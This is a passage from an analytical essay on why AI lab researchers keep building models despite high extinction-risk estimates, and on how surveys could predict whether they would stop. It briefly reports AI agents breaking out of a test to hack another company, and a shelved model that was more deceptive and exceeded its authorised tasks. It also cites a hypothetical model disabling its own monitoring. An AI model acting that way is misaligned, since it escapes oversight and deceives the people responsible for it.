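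For safety researchers, the calculation may be reversed. If a researcher's work lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, her leaving adds 83,000 expected deaths. But the same adjustment for replaceability applies to her, so if a colleague would do 95% of her work, staying saves about 4,000 expected lives. Irving makes this point when he says that a lab would partly make up for the loss of a safety researcher, and that people tend to think of their own research agenda as irreplaceable.

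A researcher who excuses the harm in her work by saying that someone else would do it anyway has to discount the good in her work for the same reason, unless she has evidence that the two differ. They may differ, since fewer people may be able to do good safety research than can build more powerful models, though this would also be a convenient conclusion for a company. Safety work can also add risk if it makes a dangerous product easier to release. Bengio says that making the next model easier to ship is the companies' main goal, and that safety efforts sometimes conflict with it.

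### Better us than them

Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's work on *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’*, he gave competition with less safety-conscious developers as one reason companies stay in the AI race. Another Anthropic employee argued in an interview that some rivals don't believe in the risks and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would be more likely to win and could hire more easily.

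This argument goes further than replaceability. It says that the careful company makes everyone safer by taking part. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is *r* if a careless company builds superintelligence first and *c* if a careful one does. If the careful company competes, it has a probability *q* of being first, but its presence makes everyone hurry, which adds a risk *a*. Competing lowers the total risk only if

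q × (r − c) > a.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the risk of extinction is 20% if a careless company wins the race and 10% if a careful one does, and that the careful company has a 30% chance of winning. By competing, it lowers the risk by three percentage points. If the extra hurry it causes adds two points, the company still reduces the risk overall, but if the hurry adds five, the company makes the world less safe even if its staff are sincere.

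Most of the criticism concerns one of these quantities. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, the columnist Parmy Olson asks why a sudden leap in AI's abilities would be safer if it happened at Anthropic. If it wouldn't, *r* and *c* are nearly the same and the benefit disappears. Coxon seems to agree. He concluded that building superhuman AI without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown is irresponsible, even with earnest safety work. Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, told Olson that he doubts there will be such a leap, in which case it matters less who is first.

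The hurry is harder to estimate. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected the pressure to grow, and he thought his colleagues were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China. On the other hand, a careful company might invent cheap safety measures that its rivals copy, which would also lower *r*, but nobody has measured any of these things.

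There is also good reason to doubt anyone's estimate of *r* − *c*. Bengio points out that each American company claims that only it would use the technology morally. At most one of these claims can be true. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, said in a Reuters report carried by The Standard that senior people at the labs have "convinced themselves that they are the good guys".

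Irving objects in the same report that the companies exaggerate how far they need each other's agreement and "could just stop unilaterally". There is a little evidence for this. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company can evidently stop for a while without consulting anyone, but this doesn't show that it could stop for years and stay in business.

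### Staying, leaving and signing

Everyone in the leading labs had access to these arguments in 2026, but people with seemingly similar views of the danger acted differently.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months. He gave up his shares there because employees must stay for six months before they own any, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. He still held shares in OpenAI. He left the industry, whereas Benton moved to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI systems. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had resigned in February. In his letter, quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

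Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* attributes their different choices to the race argument, which Hubinger decided was good enough to keep working under and Coxon did not. That is plausible, but the journalist inferred it, because Hubinger's post didn't say why he stayed.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also stayed. In his filmed interview for Palisade Research, he called a 10% chance of extinction "ridiculously high". Nanda leads a team that tries to work out what happens inside AI models. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had ended up running it by accident. He had joined as an individual researcher, and the previous leader stepped down a few months later. People often gain influence over a dangerous technology this way, without ever deciding how much risk to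 accept.

In July, before Coxon resigned, AI company staff asked the US government for help with pacing AI development. Financial Express reports that 1,386 people had signed their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, by September, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter said competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. It asked for the ability to slow down later, not a slowdown now, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

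An engineer could therefore sign the letter and keep training models without contradicting herself. Her signature is also weak evidence of how strongly she feels, because many of the people who signed were agreeing with their own management, unlike the Google employees who opposed theirs by signing the Project Maven petition.

Bengio asked for a much greater sacrifice in October, when he urged staff who truly prioritise safety to leave. He said he wasn't passing judgement on those who stay, but his essay also says that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Taken literally, that sets the acceptance threshold at zero, which almost no advanced AI project could meet, perhaps not even the one at LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI. LawZero is also recruiting, so Bengio has an interest in people taking his advice, though hardly a financial one on the scale of the companies'.

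Some people at AI companies think the risk of extinction is close to zero, so their work is consistent with their beliefs. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, dismissed the idea of AI wiping out humanity for years while he worked there. A quarter of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey put the risk at 1% or less.

We don't know how common this view is inside the labs, and the people who stay may not be typical. Irving suspects that people who expect AI's good behaviour to carry over to stronger models are more likely to stay, which would make the staff more optimistic over time. But Marks said that more senior employees are generally more concerned (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Both could be true if senior employees see more that worries them but have more reasons to stay.

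### Pay, status and absorption

Critics doubt that people stay because of arguments about risk, and the simplest alternative explanation is money. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* notes that Anthropic's public share offering in November 2026 made many of its employees millionaires and some billionaires. Marks himself listed commercial incentives among the reasons companies continue.

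Defenders of the researchers often reply that their fears are genuine. Benton says that Hubinger, his former manager, is sincere and has worked on the problem for almost a decade, since long before there was money in it. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, traces these beliefs back to the mid-2000s. This is a good answer to cynics who say the warnings are marketing, or a way to attract regulation that keeps out smaller competitors. It doesn't answer the question about pay, because someone can sincerely fear AI and still be unwilling to give up a fortune.

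Coxon's resignation shows that money didn't keep one person in the job, but it would take many more cases to show how much money matters to everyone else. If shares keep people in their jobs, more of them should leave soon after their shares vest. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, and presumably after their shares had vested. They may have stayed for the money, or they may have needed years to make up their minds. Nobody has published a count of how many people leave soon after vesting.

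Status might also motivate researchers to keep building. Several of the people Palisade interviewed said the labs celebrate employees who build new models more than those who urge caution. If so, a researcher who wants her colleagues' respect has a reason to build, whatever she thinks of the risk.

Bengio gives the best first-hand account of absorption in the work. He writes that he played down his colleagues' warnings for a long time because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that somebody else would fix it. He calls this *motivated reasoning*, which means believing something because you need it to be true. It changed his estimate of the risk as well as his behaviour, so a survey taken at the time would have shown that he thought his work was safe, with no gap between his beliefs and his behaviour.

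That can't fully explain why people who already give high estimates keep building AI. In an interview with *Time*, also carried by The Bhutanese, Coxon said he had discussed his decision with many colleagues, who broadly agreed that the industry's course was dangerous. He thought they kept working out of a kind of fatalism. They had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own part of it as safe as they could. He also said that it takes time to absorb emotionally that the whole thing might go wrong.

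Another possibility is that a 10% estimate only expresses deep uncertainty and was never meant to guide action. I doubt this is true of Hubinger, who has spent most of a decade trying to prevent the outcome he was estimating. His worry seems to have determined what he works on, even if not where he works. The explanation is more convincing for someone who gives the same estimate but works on making models more powerful.

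Bengio and Coxon are reliable sources on their own reasons, or at least the best available. Coxon is less reliable on his colleagues' reasons, and outsiders are less reliable still. We know who stayed, who left and what they said, but we can only guess whether a particular person stayed for the salary, the mission or the company of clever friends, and that person may not know either.

### What two companies did

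Companies leave clearer records than individuals because they write down rules and announce decisions. Two decisions from 2026 seem to point in opposite directions.

In February, Anthropic dropped a commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles risks from its models. The company had promised to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance that the risk was under control. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, includes the change in a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

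In a blog post that June, Anthropic said it would not slow down alone because less cautious developers might catch up. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that the same post called for a globally coordinated slowdown or temporary pause. The same reasoning probably lay behind the change in February, although the post came four months later. Amodei answered Calvin with a list of safety decisions that had lost the company money or goodwill, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic took these losses, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had left it little choice.

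In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Jasper Jackson wrote in Transformer that scrapping the model seemed like the right decision, but that OpenAI shouldn't be the one to make it.

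Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions in 2026 were of different kinds, so they don't show that Anthropic accepted more risk and OpenAI less. Anthropic changed a rule about its future conduct, and nobody has shown that it released a particular dangerous model as a result. OpenAI held back one product and released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It also had an ordinary commercial reason to hold the first one back, since few customers want software that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. We can't tell how much that reason counted, because safety concerns favored the same decision.

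A model that is safe enough to sell but dangerous to build on would better test how much risk a company accepts. Anthropic's old commitment covered roughly that situation. It didn't specify a number, but under it the company would stop at some level of unresolved risk, whatever its competitors did. Without that commitment, how much risk Anthropic will accept depends partly on what it thinks its rivals are doing, and outsiders can no longer find the limit in the policy.

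## How could a survey be designed to predict real decisions?

Outsiders who can't find a company's risk limit in its policy could ask its employees. But nobody seems to have compared AI researchers' survey answers with what they later did. A survey meant to predict decisions would have to ask for more than risk estimates and include a later follow-up on what respondents did. It also couldn't rely on the usual way of getting careful, honest answers, which is to pay for accuracy.

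### Nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end

Forecasting tournaments often use a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that pays forecasters most, on average, for reporting what they really believe. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2050, and she reports a probability of q. The organisers promise her $100 × (1 − q²) if humanity survives. If it doesn't, she gets nothing, whatever she reported. Her expected prize is

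0.9 × $100 × (1 − q²),

which is highest when q is zero. She should therefore report no risk at all, and the same would be true if she believed the risk was 1% or 50%. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares this to asking someone how likely a firm is to go bankrupt next quarter when the firm will pay for the answer only at the end of the quarter.

The organisers could instead pay a researcher $100 now, which she would repay with something extra if humanity is still here in ten years. If she thinks the risk of extinction over those ten years is 10%, she breaks even by repaying about $111. But ordinary interest of 4% a year would turn $100 into $148 over the same period, so the terms she accepts would depend mostly on how much she wants the money now.

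Even a bet that worked would reveal only a researcher's estimate of the risk, not how much risk she would accept. Her acceptance threshold isn't a forecast, so no later event can show that she misreported it. An experiment also can't impose the outcome to see what she would do.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) suggests a way to pay forecasters without waiting for the event. Organisers divide good forecasters into two groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard at finding the truth should then do the same.

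In a test of this idea, 1,284 people forecast ten things about a month ahead, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. Some could win $100 for accuracy and others for matching a panel of superforecasters, while a control group entered a random draw. On the main measure, the accuracy and matching groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group. Lehmann points out that the matching group was predicting the answers of superforecasters rather than of people like themselves, which gave them more reason to aim for the truth.

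The method can also reward false answers. If three forecasters do no work and all answer "zero", they are rewarded because their answers match. Lehmann reviews an experiment with a related scheme in which players soon coordinated on untrue answers that paid more, while people paid a fixed fee were more honest.

Private information is another difficulty. Karger and colleagues argue that large teams will usually find whatever one forecaster knows. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But outsiders can't find a confidential test result from an AI lab, so a researcher who knows about one has a reason to leave it out of her forecast.

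The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also asked people to predict each other's answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who predicted others' answers most accurately put the risk of extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the least accurate fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Perhaps people who understand others' arguments worry less. The pattern could also arise because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Anyone with an unusually high estimate would then probably guess too high for everybody else, even if their own estimate was right.

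*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends reciprocal scoring for long-range risks. This method may well improve the estimates that go into a decision, but it is less useful for predicting what an individual researcher will do, because it rewards her for reporting what others believe, while she acts on her own beliefs.

### Asking for the threshold itself

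Axios notes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. A survey can ask AI researchers whether they would tolerate that risk from AI, and ask separately how large they think the risk from AI is. Half of the researchers should get the question about tolerance first, to show whether people adjust one answer to fit the other.

Questions about how much risk people expect and how much they would accept have to describe the same situation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the risk of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Someone with a threshold of 2% would accept the risk under slow progress but not under rapid progress. The published highlights include no thresholds, but the institute could ask for them in a later survey because it surveys its expert panel repeatedly.

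The question should also state the benefit, or respondents will imagine their own. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compared how 119 AI experts and 1,100 members of the public rated various uses and effects of AI. Perceived risk lowered the overall ratings by about the same amount in both groups, but perceived benefit raised them somewhat more among experts. Participants gave ratings rather than making choices, but the results suggest that a gap between experts' and the public's thresholds could come from how they view the benefits rather than how they view the risks.

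Since the wording and the elicitation format can both change people's answers, a threshold survey should assign each of them at random.

### Choosing between projects

In a *choice experiment*, people choose between options that differ in several ways at once. An AI researcher might see this invented pair, with the further option of stopping the project:

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
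| Added risk of extinction | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Benefit | A cure for Alzheimer's disease | A cure for Alzheimer's disease |
| Delay | None | Three years |
| Rivals | Keep going | Agree to wait |

If the features vary independently across many such choices, analysts can estimate how much each feature matters. Suppose each year of delay lowers an option's appeal by 0.3 points and each extra 1-in-100,000 risk lowers it by 0.6. The researcher would then accept an extra risk of up to 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5 in 100,000, or one in 200,000, to avoid a year's delay.

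Asking what respondents would do if a rival took risks may matter most. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a paid game in which pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe move paid more and took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one, but increased the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. Players were no more careful when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, and their scores on a lottery test of risk preference didn't predict their choices. But the odds of a player making an unsafe move nearly doubled if the opponent had just made one.

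That result came from an exploratory analysis, and the evidence that falling behind makes people reckless was weaker, despite the paper's title. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas extinction would affect everyone. Still, a researcher who answers a threshold question without knowing what rivals are doing may leave out the factor that will decide what she does.

Choice experiments have a mixed record of predicting real choices. *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues, 2025) combined ten studies that compared predictions with what people did. The experiments correctly predicted the choices of 89% of the people who took up a treatment or service but only 52% of those who didn't. At those rates, if 50 of 100 people took up a treatment, the experiments would have predicted about 69. If stopping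 a project is like getting a vaccine, in that it takes effort, a survey of this kind would probably overestimate how many people would stop.

In *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, Haghani (2021) reports that many studies find hypothetical bias in how often people choose any option at all, but not in how they trade one feature against another. So the experiment could give a roughly correct estimate of how much delay researchers would accept for a given reduction in risk, even if it badly misjudges how many would stop.

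### Getting more realistic answers

Economists have several ways to reduce hypothetical bias, mostly developed for questions about money. *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018) describes an analysis by Jerrod Penn and Wuyang Hu that combined 132 studies, in which people said they would spend about twice what they really spent. The gap shrank by 41% when researchers warned people about the bias, by 95% when they stressed that the answers had consequences, and by 99% when they asked people how certain they were.

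Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, later found that warnings lower stated values by about 20%, which is consistent with the earlier figure. If people say they would pay $20 for something they would really buy for $10, a 20% cut lowers the answer to $16, closing $4 of the $10 gap.

The 99% is weaker evidence than it looks. Analysts typically count an uncertain "yes" as a "no", and *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* notes that they can use several cutoffs for what counts as certain. They can see which cutoff works when they know what people really paid. Nobody knows what extinction risk people would really accept, so analysts can't check the cutoff this way in a survey about extinction.

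Another method is to tell people that honest answers will earn them the most, without explaining how. Lehmann describes two tests:

| | Real choice | Imagined choice | Imagined, with this instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of earnings donated | 44% | 77% | 47% |
| Share voting to donate to a public good | 40% | 81% | 66% |

The instruction nearly closed the gap in the first test but only about a third of it in the second, where a warning about the bias worked equally well. Lehmann also warns that the claim may be untrue, because the underlying payment formula rewards honesty only under certain assumptions, including that everyone else is honest.

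The second part of *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, by Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, reviewed 56 tests of these and other methods. Having people swear to answer honestly made no difference to stated values in three of four choice experiments. Giving people a night to think often lowered stated values, but in one study from Africa, the people with extra time gave answers further from what they and others later did. Asking what *other people* would choose can help when respondents want to look good. For example, an AI researcher might be franker about whether her colleagues would resign than about whether she would.

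Most of these methods aim to lower answers that are too high. Researchers' stated thresholds could be too high or too low, so a warning should say that people err in both directions. For the same reason, the most promising method is to tell respondents that their answers will have consequences, but this has to be true. A company could promise, for example, that its safety board will read the results before approving the next training run. Respondents would then have a reason to exaggerate, because someone who wants AI development to slow down could help by stating a very low threshold.

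### From a number to an action

A researcher's stated risk threshold doesn't show what she would do if the risk exceeded it. A survey could therefore ask what she would do within a month if she came to believe her project had a one-in-a-million chance of causing an existential catastrophe, then repeat the question for one in 10,000 and one in 100. The answer options might be to carry on, object to a manager, refuse the work, resign or go public. Resigning and threatening to resign should be separate options, which they weren't in the 2019 survey about autonomous weapons.

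No study seems to have tested such questions on catastrophic risk. The best reason to expect them to work is that intentions to do something specific predict behaviour much better than general attitudes do. Their weakness is that they ask about probabilities, whereas a researcher at a lab will see a worrying test result or hear that a safeguard has failed. The survey should therefore also ask what evidence would make her stop.

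A researcher may be willing to stop only if others do. A 2026 proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, would survey lab employees about a conditional pledge to stop working on more powerful models for a set number of months if enough people at every leading lab also signed. If many researchers would sign but few would stop alone, fear of acting alone would explain their conduct better than a high tolerance for risk.

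### An invented study of 200 researchers

Suppose 200 AI researchers take part in a study that combines these ideas. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Each researcher states a threshold for her own project twice, a month apart. In random order, she gives the highest acceptable chance of causing a catastrophe and the lowest acceptable chance of avoiding one. A minimum 99.9% chance of avoiding a catastrophe is the same threshold as a maximum 0.1% chance of causing one.

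With the danger wording, 80 researchers would accept a risk of 0.1% or more, and with the safety wording 104 would. The framing difference is

(104 − 80) ÷ 200 = 12 percentage points.

Behind this, 36 people accept the risk only with the safety wording and 12 only with the danger wording. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(36 + 12 − 24²/200) ÷ 200 = 6.6 points,

so the true difference is probably between 5 and 19 points. The 48 people who changed sides also have no settled view on a 0.1% risk, so it would be unfair to accuse them of acting against it.

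Each researcher then writes a stopping condition, such as "I will leave this project within 30 days if the model disables its own monitoring in a test". Outside judges who don't know what the researcher did afterwards decide whether the condition has been met. Researchers who judged their own conditions could redefine them under pressure, as NASA did when its engine blades cracked.

Two years later, the organisers are still in touch with 150 of the 200. The judges find that 30 of them saw their condition met, and 12 of those 30 stopped:

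- Share whose stopping condition was met: 30 ÷ 150 = 20%
- Share of those who acted on it: 12 ÷ 30 = 40%

With only 30 people, chance alone makes any true rate from about 25% to 58% plausible, so the result would not justify reporting that 60% of researchers ignore their own limits.

Dropout adds more uncertainty. If all 50 missing researchers saw their conditions met and carried on, the share who acted would be 12 ÷ 80, or 15%. If all 50 saw their conditions met and stopped, it would be 62 ÷ 80, or 78%. More realistically, if 10 of the 50 saw their conditions met, the same rate as among the others, the share would be between 30% and 55%, depending on what those 10 did. People who resign lose their work email, so the study could easily lose the people who acted. The organisers should collect private email addresses at the start.

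The study would be too small to show reliably whether answers predict decisions. For example, 8 of the 15 people with lower thresholds might stop, compared with 4 of the 15 with higher ones. Even if answers and decisions were unrelated, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. To detect a difference of this size reliably, the organisers would need roughly 100 people whose conditions had been met, and therefore nearly 700 participants at the start.

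The organisers would need to interview the 18 people who kept working before calling them inconsistent. Their company might have fixed the fault, or a rival might have released something worse. Some might have asked to leave the project and been unable to. The organisers should ask at the start of the survey whether each person can stop work without a manager's permission, so that they can later tell who didn't want to stop from who couldn't.

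### Names, employers and promises

Following people for two years requires knowing who they are, so the study couldn't be anonymous like the AAAS survey. A university could keep names separate from the answers and publish only totals, though even a total might identify someone if only one person at a company stopped work.

Some employees would still be taking a real risk. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* concludes that there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address, and notes that foreign staff on some US visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. It also says the survey would probably need approval from an ethics board. Recruiting through employers would make it easier to confirm who works there and which projects stopped, but staff might then give the answers their managers wanted. Recruiting independently would probably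 mean fewer replies, and confidentiality agreements could stop people from reporting whether their condition had been met.

Writing down a stopping condition might also change what people do. Social psychologists have found that people who make a commitment tend to keep it, which is the reasoning behind honesty oaths. But the oath experiments tested survey answers, not decisions made two years later. To measure the effect, the organisers could recruit more participants, randomly assign everyone to state thresholds either with or without written stopping conditions, and compare how many in each group stop a project for any reason. If 18 of 150 stopped in the group that wrote conditions and 9 of 150 in the other, the rate would have doubled, but the difference could still be due to chance. If a larger study confirmed the effect, the survey would be a worse guide to what other researchers do,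 and companies would have a good reason to ask their staff for stopping conditions.
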